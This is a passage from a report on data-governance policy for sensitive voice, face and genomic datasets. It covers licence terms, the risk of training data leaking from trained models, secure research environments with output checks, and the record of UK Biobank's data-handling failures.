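The dataset also carries a CC0 licence, under which a publisher waives its copyright and lets anyone use the material for any purpose. The restrictions therefore have to come from the platform's terms and a note on the dataset's page. Someone who got a copy from a colleague might never have accepted either.

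People who downloaded an earlier version of Common Voice from Hugging Face agreed to a simpler condition, promising not to "attempt to determine the identity of speakers". In the forum thread *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a developer asked whether this ruled out training speaker identification models altogether. The condition could be read as forbidding only putting names to the volunteers, or as also forbidding training a model to tell them apart. Data holders could avoid this ambiguity by stating whether users may train such a model, whose voices they may test it on and whether they may release it.

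A permitted use can also become more dangerous after people have recorded their voices. Convincing synthetic voices once required many hours of speech from one person, but newer systems can imitate someone from a short sample. A contributor to *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, a discussion about Common Voice, argued that this has changed what people can do with the same data. Volunteers who read a few sentences to help with speech recognition may now have provided enough speech for someone to clone their voices.

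*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) lists cloning, impersonation, damage to reputation and identity theft among the risks to voice contributors, and argues that they have received little systematic attention. Mozilla could prohibit new users of Common Voice from cloning voices. It has distributed the collection only through the Data Collective since October 2025, so it can require everyone who downloads it there to accept new terms. But it can't revoke the CC0 licence on copies that people already have.

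### The withdrawn face datasets

The best-known example of data remaining in use after withdrawal comes from face and person recognition. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University, and MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs Microsoft had collected from the web. Both institutions withdrew their datasets in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets or Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs that its creators had not withdrawn.

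People kept using the withdrawn data. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarises press coverage of the study, reports that copies remained online and that hundreds of papers relied on the data. Some researchers had added masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic.

Altered versions like these are derived datasets, made by changing, extending or combining existing ones. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Arvind Narayanan reports at least 20 that incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild. A derived dataset can have a new name, host and licence, so it may stay online after the original has gone, and its users may not know where the pictures came from.

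Trained models spread the problem further, because a developer could download a network that somebody else had trained on MS-Celeb-1M and never handle the photographs. Peng and colleagues found that unclear licences contributed to the ethical problems, and that some models trained on non-commercial data had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could rely on such a licence without realising that it conflicted with the dataset's terms.

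This history is only partly relevant to gated data, because the face datasets were easy to obtain and their publishers had no close relationship with most users. A holder with a list of vetted recipients can recall copies more effectively, as NIH did with the human DNA sequences it had released by mistake. But the study relied on published papers, so it would have missed a company that quietly kept using the photographs in a product. Continued use was probably higher than the study found.

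Later work on voice data suggests that tracing copies would be at least as difficult. Leschanowsky and colleagues found 185 families of training datasets in speaker recognition papers from 2012 to 2021. These families overlapped. For example, the evaluation sets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology came mostly from two older collections, Switchboard and Mixer. Papers named datasets inconsistently and sometimes left out the version. Speakers also appear in several releases of Switchboard and can't be matched from one release to the next. If a speaker withdrew consent, even a willing organisation would find it hard to remove all of that person's recordings. There seems to be no similar count of how often people keep using gated voice data after a withdrawal.

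### How terms change in a derived dataset

Restrictions can disappear even when the people who build a derived dataset take licensing seriously. *Dataset Card for WordSpoof*, by Gómez and Gibson, describes a collection of 208,734 single-word clips, about a third of them synthetic, that the company Clearspeed built in 2026 to test whether software can detect synthetic voices. The real clips come from Google and Common Voice under open licences. Google's licence prevents anyone who passes the clips on from adding restrictions, and Common Voice's CC0 terms leave no rights that could support new ones. The collection's non-commercial licence therefore covers the synthetic clips and the collection as a whole, but not the individual real clips.

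To get access to WordSpoof, users must promise not to impersonate anyone. The conditions on the request page do not repeat Common Voice's ban on identifying speakers, so a user could download the volunteers' voices without promising not to identify them.

The WordSpoof terms are unusually clear about trained models. Users may train a model for research, but "a research checkpoint must not become a product checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model). This rule applies to any model trained on the whole collection, even though two-thirds of the clips would allow commercial use on their own. Clearspeed withholds its own trained detectors because releasing them would break the terms of some of the voice generators it used.

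### Why a trained model is a hard case

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that software repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the model's answers on the training records. Usually nobody can open that file and read a patient's record or play a recording, so a user can plausibly argue that the model is not a copy of the data.

That argument fails for some models. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each new recording with stored examples, so anyone who receives the classifier also receives the examples. Speaker recognition networks can have a similar problem because they commonly learn by sorting recordings by speaker, and the last layer holds a row of numbers for each person in the training data. In ECAPA-TDNN, each patient's row would have 192 numbers and work much like a voiceprint. Developers normally discard this layer before using the network, but a careless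 release could include it.

Other models can memorise records without storing them in any obvious place, especially records that are unusual or that appear many times in the training data. A speech synthesiser may be able to reproduce a patient's voice on request, because its developers trained it to reproduce voices. Someone who bought the model could then make the patient appear to say anything, without having the original recording.

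If an agreement treats a model trained on the dataset as data, the user generally can't sell the model and must delete it when the project ends. If it treats the model as a research result, the user can publish it and keep it forever. Many agreements don't make clear which applies.

### What attackers can get out of a model

Membership inference attacks reveal whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. Extraction attacks recover all or part of a training record.

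A simple membership attack works because models often make smaller errors on records they trained on. The attacker runs a record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. As with matching voices, the value of the guess depends on how many people the attacker has to consider. Suppose an attack flags 10% of the people who were in the training data and 1% of those who weren't. If the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, the attack flags 10 of them and 99 others, so about 9% of the people it flags were in the data. But if the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain colleague was in the data, a positive result raises that to about 91%. If the model was trained only on people with Parkinson's disease, a correct guess also reveals the colleague's diagnosis.

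In 2024 Guangke Chen and colleagues showed that membership inference can work on speaker recognition systems even if the attacker's recordings of a person are different from those in the training data. To find out whether a patient's voice was used in training, an attacker could try a podcast the patient spoke on instead of the clinic recording.

Extraction has produced more striking results, mostly from models trained on public data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and some contained names, telephone numbers or addresses. In 2023 Carlini and another team recovered about 100 training pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They targeted 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated pictures, and the attack rarely succeeded even on those.

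In 2022, Ehsan Amid and colleagues masked names in audiobook recordings with noise, then had a speech recognition model trained on the original recordings transcribe the masked versions. The model filled in the correct name 11.8% of the time and some name from its training data 55.2% of the time. A similar model trained on clinical interviews could reveal a name that reviewers had removed from the transcripts but missed in the training audio.

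None of these results gives a leakage rate for a model trained on 1,000 patients. The risk depends on the model, how many times it was trained on each record and what access an attacker has, so a data holder would need to test the particular model.

Developers can also limit leakage during training. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no one person's data can change the result very much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any outcome S,

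Pr(S with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without them)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, a membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can catch at most about 2.7% of the people in the training data, so the attack that caught 10% would be impossible. The guarantee has to cover all of a person's recordings together, because protecting each recording separately still lets an attacker combine evidence from several. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss can be greatest for people with rare conditions, who provide few examples.

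### Rules on models trained on gated data

NIH's agreement limits selling, sharing and keeping controlled data, and it applies the same limits to "data derivatives", which it defines as data derived from controlled datasets. Its examples include datasets in which researchers have estimated missing genetic values, and NIH can designate others. The definition does not mention trained models, and another clause allows commercial products that result from "the knowledge gained" in the project. A company and NIH could therefore disagree about whether a model trained on the data is knowledge or a data derivative.

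Under NIH's 2025 notice on generative AI, users may not share a generative model trained on controlled genomic data with people outside the approved project, or keep it after the project closes, because such models can reveal their training data. This protects participants from having their data extracted, but it also makes it harder for other scientists to check the work or build on it. The notice is about generative models, so it is less clear whether the same limits apply to a model that only predicts the risk of a disease.

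European law can apply regardless of the contract's terms. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain such data by querying it.

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models that it had developed with customers' photographs. A data holder can't order this itself, so it would have to require deletion of models in the agreement or persuade a court to order deletion.

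Without such a duty, withdrawing consent may affect only the dataset. When someone in FHIBE withdraws, Sony removes their pictures, releases a new version and emails users asking them to delete the old one. But participants agree in advance that withdrawal won't affect software or algorithms that others have already derived from their data. Hutiri and Hoag describe a ban on most training, which should at least keep the number of affected models small.

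Sony has since ended the licences of everyone who downloaded FHIBE from its own site, according to its *Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated in October. These users must delete all copies, and can get the dataset again through the Mozilla Data Collective if they accept the terms there. Sony's notice includes no procedure for checking that they have deleted their copies.

### Sending gated data to outside AI services

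Researchers can also put gated data into somebody else's model, for instance by uploading an interview to a transcription service or pasting patient records into a chatbot. The company that runs the service may keep the files, let its staff read them or use them for training. Using these services transfers the data to a company that has not signed the agreement, even if the researcher thinks of it as analysis.

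NIH forbids users to share controlled genomic data with public AI tools, and PhysioNet bars outside services that retain its sensitive data. Mozilla Data Collective more broadly bars users from acquiring a dataset to store it on another platform or server unless the licence permits this. That rule could cover an upload to an AI service. Read literally, it could also cover storage on a university's own server, so users need to check each licence.

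When a researcher customises a hosted model with gated data, the company hosting it holds both the uploaded recordings and a new set of weights trained on them. Deleting the files from the researcher's laptop at the end of the project removes neither. Running a model on the university's own computers avoids the transfer, but the university still has to decide what to do with any weights it trains.

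### A speaker-verification model trained on patients

In a hypothetical case, a start-up obtains recordings of 1,000 patients with slurred speech, labelled with codes instead of names. To let people with speech disorders log in to their bank accounts by voice, it trains a speaker-verification model, discards the layer that has a row for each patient, and sells the model to a bank. Nobody tries to find out who the patients are, so the start-up has probably obeyed a simple ban on re-identification.

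The table applies the terms of five existing agreements and datasets as if they covered these recordings.

| Terms | Training the model | Selling the model |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Allowed if it is part of the approved project | Forbidden if the model is a data derivative, arguably allowed if it is knowledge gained |
| FHIBE, as Hutiri and Hoag describe it | Forbidden, unless the model counts as a tool for reducing bias | Depends on the same exception |
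| *BLEEP* | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without a commercial licence |
| WordSpoof, by Gómez and Gibson | Allowed only for non-commercial purposes | Forbidden |
| TidyVoiceX_ASV, from the TidyVoice2026 Challenge | Allowed | Not clearly forbidden |

Small differences in wording can decide the case. The *BLEEP* access page forbids using the recordings for speaker verification, which would seem to rule out training. Further down, the page forbids speaker verification "on any released speaker", so the start-up could argue that it verifies only bank customers, none of whom are in the dataset. Under the FHIBE terms, it could argue that a model designed for people with speech disorders reduces bias. Sony could reply that the exception covers tools for correcting other models, and that almost any product for an underserved group would otherwise qualify.

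The bank is harder to control than the start-up because it never accepted the data holder's terms. It could use the model to search recordings of callers for a particular person, or sell the model to a firm that runs membership attacks to find out who has a speech disorder. The holder could require the start-up to impose the same restrictions on every buyer, but would then depend on the start-up to enforce them.

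If the start-up kept the sale secret, the holder could still look for evidence with membership inference. In the earlier example, an attack flagged 10% of the people in the training data and 1% of everyone else. One positive result would prove little, but the holder could test all 1,000 patients. It would expect about 100 positive results if the start-up had used their recordings and about 10 if it had not. A count near 100 would be very hard to explain by chance, provided the holder had measured the false positive rate on similar patients whose recordings it had never released. The holder would also need enough access to the bank's system to run the test, which the bank might refuse.

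### Whether every trained model should count as data

Treating every trained model as data would be the simplest rule. Users could not avoid a restriction on recordings by training a model on them, and committees would not have to judge how much each model had memorised. The rule would suit a speech synthesiser trained on patients' recordings, since the model could reproduce what the agreement was supposed to protect.

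The rule would be excessive for many other models. A formula that estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from pitch and speaking rate might have three weights, and nobody could recover a patient's voice from three numbers. If the researchers had to destroy the formula at the end of the project, no clinic could use it, and the patients' recordings would have done very little good.

A better default would be to restrict each model until the data holder agrees to its release. The holder could approve simple formulas quickly. For larger models, it could require the user to remove any stored examples or speaker vectors and report the results of membership and extraction tests. If users train the model inside a secure analysis environment, the holder can check this before the model leaves. The tests cover only known attacks, and many small data holders lack the staff to assess them, so some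 models would probably stay restricted unnecessarily and others would reveal personal data after release.

The holder would also have to decide whether the participants' consent covers the buyer's planned use. Even if the start-up's model passed every leakage test, patients who gave their voices for medical research could reasonably object to a bank using them.

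## Analysis inside a secure environment

Many of the problems with storage, deletion and unexpected reuse begin when a recipient gets a copy of the data. In a secure analysis environment, users instead work on the data holder's computers and take away only their results. British bodies also call this a trusted research environment or a secure data environment. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments (TRE) Green Paper* (2021) set out the case for bringing researchers to the data instead of sending them extracts.

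When researchers analyse data inside a secure environment, the holder no longer has to rely on hundreds of universities to encrypt laptops, wipe old drives and admit mistakes. It can log what each user does and close the accounts when a project ends. But it has to control who logs in, what they bring in and what they take out, and a failure in any of these controls could expose the whole dataset. Logs also don't achieve much if nobody acts on them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that holders must link logging and secure environments to institutions' accountability for how people use the data.

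Control over uploads is particularly useful for voice recordings. If users can't upload named recordings or reach podcast sites from inside the environment, they have nothing to compare a patient's voice with. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the operator also decides how much computing power each user gets. The operator therefore knows roughly what an insider could attempt. These controls don't stop a user from recognising a patient by ear.

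### One project from login to release

Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds genomes and health records from NHS patients, tells participants that researchers "can only take away the answers to their questions". Its *What you can and can't export* gives the rules for keeping that promise, in enough detail to trace a project through the system. Suppose a university team wants to know whether people with a certain gene variant lose their hearing earlier than others.

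After the project is approved and the team is trained, each member gets a personal login. Genomics England's *Data security* forbids sharing logins, and the company can ban a whole institution if a user deliberately breaches the system's security.

The login opens a virtual machine, which looks like an ordinary desktop but runs on the holder's servers. Users can paste text in but not out, according to Genomics England. They can open approved websites but not most of the internet, and they can't share folders with their own computers. They can bring in packaged software. If the team wants to add hearing tests from its own clinic, the files have to pass through the airlock. *Airlock*, by Sato and O'Donovan, describes it as a gateway for data going in as well as out. Staff check that the team owns the data and has the right consents.

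When the analysis is finished, the researchers fill in a form explaining what each file contains and why they need to export it. The project must have had approval for at least 30 days. A member of the airlock team reviews every file by hand, checks that it fits the approved project and considers what it could reveal when combined with earlier exports. The reviewers include experts in data security, clinical research and ethics, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *The Generation Study*.

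Much of the review concerns small details. In one of Genomics England's fictional examples, reviewers reject a description of a 49-year-old who had an appendectomy in 2016 and has dyslexia. They approve a version that gives the age as 40 to 50, drops the year of the operation and refers to the dyslexia only as a specific learning disability. The hearing team can export and publish its files if they pass; otherwise it has to revise them and apply again.

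### Small counts and the subtraction problem

The most common rule sets a minimum for each count in a table. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) presents software that helps with output checking and has a default minimum of 10. Genomics England masks counts of one to four as "<5" if they describe people's health or other potentially identifying details. Hiding a small count is called suppression. The holder can also round every count, for example to the nearest five.

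Other outputs need their own rules:

- An exact minimum or maximum, such as the age of the oldest patient, is one person's value, so checkers normally refuse it.
- If two people account for 90% or more of a total, such as a hospital's spending, either of them could subtract their own share and closely estimate the other's.
- A regression with as many coefficients as people can fit everyone's answer exactly, so the software by default requires at least 10 more observations than coefficients.
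- For bulk exports of gene variants, Genomics England requires a frequency of at least 0.005 and a count of at least 20.

Masking one cell in a table is sometimes not enough. If the table lists 8 people with skin cancer, 11 with lung cancer, "<5" with breast cancer and a total of 22, anyone can work out that the hidden number is 3. Genomics England would reject that table but accept one that gives the total as 20–24.

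The same subtraction can work across two tables that are each acceptable alone. In this invented example, a voice clinic's patients appear in two exports.

| Export | Depression | No depression |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 24 | 37 |
| Patients who speak English at home | 23 | 37 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 |

Every exported count is well above 10, but the difference shows that exactly one patient speaks another language at home, and that this patient has depression. Anyone who knows that Mrs Evans is the clinic's only Welsh-speaking patient can learn her diagnosis from these counts.

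Rounding to the nearest five would turn both 24 and 23 into 25 and hide the difference. But 23 and 22 would round to 25 and 20, and someone who knew that the groups differed by only one person could still infer the diagnosis. When two counts differ by one, rounding fails this way about one time in five.

Disclosures that come from comparing two tables are hard to catch because the second table may come from another team a year later. An environment that has released 1,000 tables has 499,500 pairs to compare. Preen and colleagues' software doesn't yet look for differences between tables, partly because it checks each table as the researcher produces it and partly because many organisations have no clear rules for comparing them. Genomics England asks its reviewers to consider earlier exports. It also asks researchers to confirm that they haven't used the same made-up participant numbers in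 another export, because readers could use repeated numbers to link a participant's details across papers.

### Why results can contain people's records

A simple download block covers only the files that the data holder supplied. A user can open one of those files inside the environment, rename a column, round the ages and save the table under a new name. The system then treats the new file as the user's own work, even though it still has a row for every participant. UK Biobank (2026) believes that people took data from its platform by modifying files in this way, when the platform blocked downloads of source files but had no airlock.

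Researchers can also export individual records by accident. A notebook of code may display the first few rows of a table, and a scatter plot has a point for each person. In R, a popular statistics language, saving the result of the standard regression command also saves a copy of the data it used. Genomics England therefore refuses binary files, which reviewers can't simply open and read, but it accepts zip files because its team can unpack them.

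Limits on file size would stop some bulk copying but would protect voice data poorly, because a speaker vector of 192 numbers takes up less than a kilobyte. Vectors for all 1,370 participants in Bridge2AI-Voice would fit in about one megabyte, and a hurried reviewer could mistake them for an ordinary table of acoustic measurements. A determined user could also hide information in the last decimal places of a legitimate table. Output checking makes large-scale theft much harder, but it can't guarantee that nothing gets out.

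### Checking by people and by software

Human checkers can consider context. A zero in a table may reveal that nobody in a small town earned more than a certain amount, which is information about everyone there. A zero for cancer of an organ among people born without that organ is harmless. A fixed rule would treat both the same way. Many environments therefore apply limits by default but let researchers argue for exceptions. The researcher has to show that the output is safe and important and that the case is exceptional, and the checker decides.

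This takes skilled staff, and Preen and colleagues cite a British research programme's finding that staff shortages are preventing secure environments from growing. According to *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank expects its planned manual checks to have limited capacity and aims to automate them by early 2027.

Fully automated systems avoid the queue for output checking by restricting what users can do. DataSHIELD, for example, lets researchers analyse data held at several sites through special commands and never shows them the underlying records. Its fixed rules allow some outputs that checkers would normally refuse, such as minimum and maximum values.

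Preen and colleagues' project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), combines the two methods. A researcher working in Python, R or Stata adds the word "acro" to ordinary commands. The software then tests each output against the environment's limits, shows which cells fail and can suppress them. A "pass" means only that the output has met the minimum checks. The software also records the researcher's justification for any exception requested. A human checker then reviews the output and the test results, and accepts or rejects any request for an exception.

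Public Health Scotland and the Welsh health databank SAIL are among the organisations introducing the software. It should check outputs more consistently than tired staff working through hundreds of tables, and it lets researchers fix simple problems before joining the review queue. Neither benefit shows how many disclosures it prevents. A secure environment could measure that by planting known disclosures among ordinary outputs and counting how many a person, the software and the two together catch.

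### Checking a trained model before it leaves

Rules written for tables do not fit trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing guidelines did not deal with these models adequately. A British project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations in 2022, and some of its researchers helped to build SACRO-ML, a set of free tools. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe the tools in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*.

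SACRO-ML runs some of its checks before training. For instance, a decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions, and common software allows a final group of one person by default, so the tree can store that person's result. SACRO-ML warns the researcher about such settings and compares them with the environment's limits. It also detects whether someone has changed the settings without retraining the model.

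After training, the tools run simulated attacks on the model. Some test whether it reveals who was in the training data. One of these gives the attacker far more information than a real one would have, because staff can't predict what methods people will use after the release. Another attack uses the model to fill in a missing value in each record. If it recovers the correct value for 30% of people in the training data but only 20% of similar people outside it, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 suggests that the model is leaking personal details. These tests suit a model that predicts a diagnosis, but for a speech synthesiser, the holder would also need to test whether it can reproduce a patient's voice.

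A model that passes the attack tests may still be unsafe. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. With 1,000 training records, staff should expect one false flag on average, and they would see three or more about 8% of the time even if the model leaked nothing. The test could therefore miss a model that exposes two or three people.

That is a problem under the draft guidelines on anonymisation that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026, which require the risk to be insignificant for every individual. The draft calls for testing but doesn't explain how to establish that a test works. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods on cases where they know the answer, then report the smallest leak they can detect. The operators of a secure environment could do this by training a model to memorise certain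 records and checking whether the test finds them.

The holder can also keep the model inside the environment and let outsiders send it questions. This gives outsiders less than the weights would, and the holder can withdraw the service if somebody discovers a new attack. The campaign group medConfidential would restrict exports further. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can test any useful model inside the environment and should take out only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. It criticises the team behind a model trained on English health records for claiming success without having requested any output checks.

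Keeping models inside the secure environment would be the safest policy for large models that may have memorised patients' records. But Smith and colleagues point out that other scientists then can't reproduce a result, and clinics can't use the model. For a small model that passes well-validated tests, these drawbacks probably outweigh the remaining risk.

### Recordings and images

Voice recordings need less storage than genomic data. The 190 hours of Bridge2AI-Voice recordings would take up about 22 gigabytes at a common quality for speech research (16,000 samples a second, two bytes per sample). The raw data from sequencing one person's genome can take up more.

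Computing power is harder to provide. Modern speech and image models usually need graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. If one costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost about $4,000 a week, and a team may have to train a model many times before it works. The operator has to supply these chips or let users rent them within the environment. More computing power also makes attacks easier, so the holder has to consider security as well as convenience.

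An airlock for recordings that followed Genomics England's export rules would block audio clips, photographs and most files of model weights, because they are binary files. Researchers could still export error rates, averages over large groups and their own code. If they needed a sample voice or face for a paper, they could use one from a volunteer who had agreed to publication.

No technical control can reliably stop people from recording a voice they are allowed to hear. A user can hold a phone next to the loudspeaker, just as they can photograph a screen. Genomics England forbids screenshots, but such a rule relies on users' honesty, and a secure environment is meant to reduce that reliance. A data holder could play only short clips, log each one and add a faint signal that identifies the listener if a copy appears online. For the most sensitive recordings, it could require people to listen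 in a supervised room without phones.

Many projects don't require anyone to listen to the recordings. A team that trains a detector can run its code on thousands of recordings and see only the scores. A speech therapist who rates hoarseness has to hear the patients, but the data holder's own staff might be able to do that work. Allowing playback only for projects that need it would reduce the risk that researchers secretly record the audio or accidentally recognize a speaker.

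### The UK's July 2026 guidance

The UK government made secure environments its official standard for major collections of human genomic data on 2 July 2026, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance, which ministers summarised for Parliament in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), applies to four government-funded bodies: Genomics England, Our Future Health, UK Biobank and the NIHR BioResource.

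These bodies should provide genomic data through secure environments with an "appropriately robust" airlock that controls the data and tools moving in and out. They should assess each user and the organisation sponsoring the project, and normally refuse those with a history of breaches or misuse. Projects must aim to improve health or bring wider public benefit. The guidance also covers physical security and the risk from the data holders' own staff.

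The guidance counts a login from abroad as an international transfer, even though the data may never leave a British server. The data holder must complete a risk assessment before giving access from a country whose data protection the UK has not formally recognised as adequate.

Genomics England and Our Future Health already had airlocks (*The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes Our Future Health's), so UK Biobank probably has to change the most to follow the guidance. The guidance does not cover collections of voices or faces, though their holders could adopt the same controls. The Health Research Authority (HRA) welcomed the guidance but stressed that output controls are only one part of research governance, and that a project's sponsor remains responsible for overseeing how access to data fits with the research as a whole.

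### Objections from researchers

Researchers who already have powerful computers at their university may have to pay to use those of the secure environment. Experts at a 2023 government meeting expected computing costs to rise as genetic datasets grew, according to the Government Office for Science's *How will human genome databases change between now and 2030*. Users also depend on one system. When UK Biobank suspended its platform in April 2026, researchers complained of interrupted analyses, lost paid time and threatened thesis deadlines.

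Downloads also cost money, but different people pay, because recipients must secure their own computers. Wake Forest had to pause access to NIH's data while it upgraded its computers, and many other universities face the same security standard. It may be cheaper for one holder to secure one environment than for hundreds of recipients to secure their own. This would not help students who can't afford the computing charges, so holders would need to offer some free time on their systems.

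Restrictions on software are a more persistent complaint. Researchers who normally install whatever they need, or ask an online AI tool to fix their code, will work more slowly without open internet access. Holders can reduce the delay by approving common packages in advance and running AI models inside the environment. Genomics England also lets teams export data for work that its staff can't find a way to do inside. The exported data must not describe individuals, and the team must delete them afterwards, so the arrangement again relies partly on trust.

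Separate environments also make datasets hard to combine. A team that wants to train one Parkinson's detector on recordings from five hospitals may find that no hospital allows its audio to leave. The team can send its code to each hospital and combine the results, but training a shared model this way requires exchanging weights repeatedly, and manually reviewing each exchange could take longer than the training.

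Remote access can make research easier for people abroad, because they need only an ordinary computer and an internet connection. But Our Future Health reviews the country where researchers and their organisations are based before it grants access, and the new British guidance may add paperwork for users in countries whose data protection the UK has not formally recognised. Scientists in those countries can reasonably object that the airlock checks their files in the same way as anyone else's. The data holder's best reply is that it also relies on investigations and penalties, which are much harder to carry out when the user and their employer are outside the jurisdiction of courts in the holder's country.

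## What happened at UK Biobank, 2012 to 2026

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions, gave blood and other samples, and let the charity follow their health through their medical records. They also agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use the data for health research in the public interest. More than 20,000 scientists have since received approval, and the public record of what went wrong is more detailed than for any other gated dataset.

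Much of that record comes from a report that UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published in June 2026, after people had offered participants' data for sale online. The committee admits several failures in the report, but this was not an outside investigation. All five committee members already sat on other UK Biobank committees. The charity's general counsel was both the committee's secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. An unnamed outside risk expert advised the committee and contributed a separate commentary.

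### Twelve years of downloads

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them pseudonymised data to analyse on their own computers. Each institution first signed a three-year Material Transfer Agreement, the charity's form of data use agreement. The institution promised to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended.

UK Biobank describes this system in terms of the Five Safes. Staff vetted the researchers and projects and removed direct identifiers from the data. For "safe settings", the agreement required good security, but UK Biobank did not control the computers researchers used. For "safe outputs", staff reviewed publications but did not control the files that left those computers.

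At first each project received only the data it needed for a stated question. In 2016 and 2017, when genetic data became available, UK Biobank also began to give researchers broader datasets for exploratory work. This probably led to more discoveries, but a lost copy could now reveal more about each person. Applications from abroad rose substantially, especially from the United States. In 2019 UK Biobank held a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data.

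Whole genome sequences were too large to send out. UK Biobank used £20 million from the medical charity Wellcome to set up an online Research Analysis Platform, which opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. Users could never download the sequences from it, but for almost three years they could still download most other data.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all research. That August it finished marking its data files as non-downloadable in thousands of existing project workspaces. By then it had sent data to more than 4,000 projects, and about 3,000 of these were still running and could keep their copies. Some medical imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank allowed exemptions. About 200 institutions had an exemption in 2026.

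In April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data had still not finished, and about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Some may have deleted the data and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank could not tell which. Its agreement gave it the right to audit deletion, which the NIH and Bridge2AI-Voice agreements do not include, but in June 2026 the Oversight Committee still had to recommend a programme of audits.

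The platform blocked downloads only of the files UK Biobank had supplied, and nobody checked the results that users exported. UK Biobank relied only on policy and training to stop users from including participants' records in those exports.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks before the publicly known cases in which people exploited this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to add records from family doctors to the platform until such checks existed. Researchers continued to use the hospital diagnoses already on the platform without them. UK Biobank estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to develop an automated system. It spent about a year on the specification and started looking for suppliers in February 2026. A smaller manual system or a temporary limit on exports would have slowed research but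 could have reduced the risk in the meantime.

### Disputes over approved users

Some earlier controversies concerned approved users. In 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to its data, despite an early pledge that insurers would not get it. Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, defended insurance research as in the public interest and pointed out that the data were de-identified.

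Critics replied that participants still have a stake in how companies use de-identified data. An insurer could learn that people with a certain combination of habits and test results tend to fall ill, then charge all such customers more, including participants whom nobody had identified. The strength of this objection depends on what an insurer does with its findings, which reviewers can only partly predict before the research starts.

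The 2024 dispute was about whether people without permission had obtained the data. Members of a group that promotes racist pseudoscience claimed on film to have the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ editorial by Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley (2026). The Guardian reported the claim in October 2024. UK Biobank called the article "highly misleading and irresponsible" in *A message to our participants* (2024).

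Neither the group's boast nor UK Biobank's denial is conclusive. The group had a motive to exaggerate, and although UK Biobank could check whether it had approved the people involved, it could not easily rule out that an approved user had given them a copy. A few rows of the group's data would have been much better evidence, because staff can often trace such rows to a project.

In 2025, intelligence officials expressed concern after one in five successful applications came from China, according to Rocher and Morley's editorial. This dispute was about the risk of approved access, since a researcher who follows every rule may still work under a government that can demand the data. UK Biobank consulted British government bodies, including the National Protective Security Authority, about certain categories of applicant.

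### Participant data in public code

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the computer code behind their results. Some researchers uploaded participants' data with it, usually to GitHub, a website for sharing code. This can happen if someone publishes a whole project folder and forgets that it contains a data file.

UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. Collins (2026) says in a letter to participants that the researcher removed the data immediately and that UK Biobank reminded all approved researchers of the rules. As more journals asked for code, staff found more cases. UK Biobank introduced compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it, and daily automated searches of code websites.

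It also sent the websites legal notices asking them to take the files down. By April 2026, Rocher, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had counted 110 notices, covering 197 repositories (online project folders) belonging to 170 developers.

The 197 repositories are strong evidence that training and contracts, which were already in place, were not enough to prevent careless uploads. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2026) sees the notices as an admission that UK Biobank had lost control of its data and had no effective way to contact the researchers who had published them. The notices are weaker evidence for that, because writing to the host may be the quickest way to remove a file even if UK Biobank knows who posted it. A rise in the count could also partly reflect more thorough searching by UK Biobank.

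Collins says that only a small proportion of researchers made this mistake, and the count is consistent with that. Even if all 170 developers were approved researchers, they would make up less than 1% of all approved researchers. However, one person's mistake can expose data on most participants. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that one of the exposed datasets contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants.

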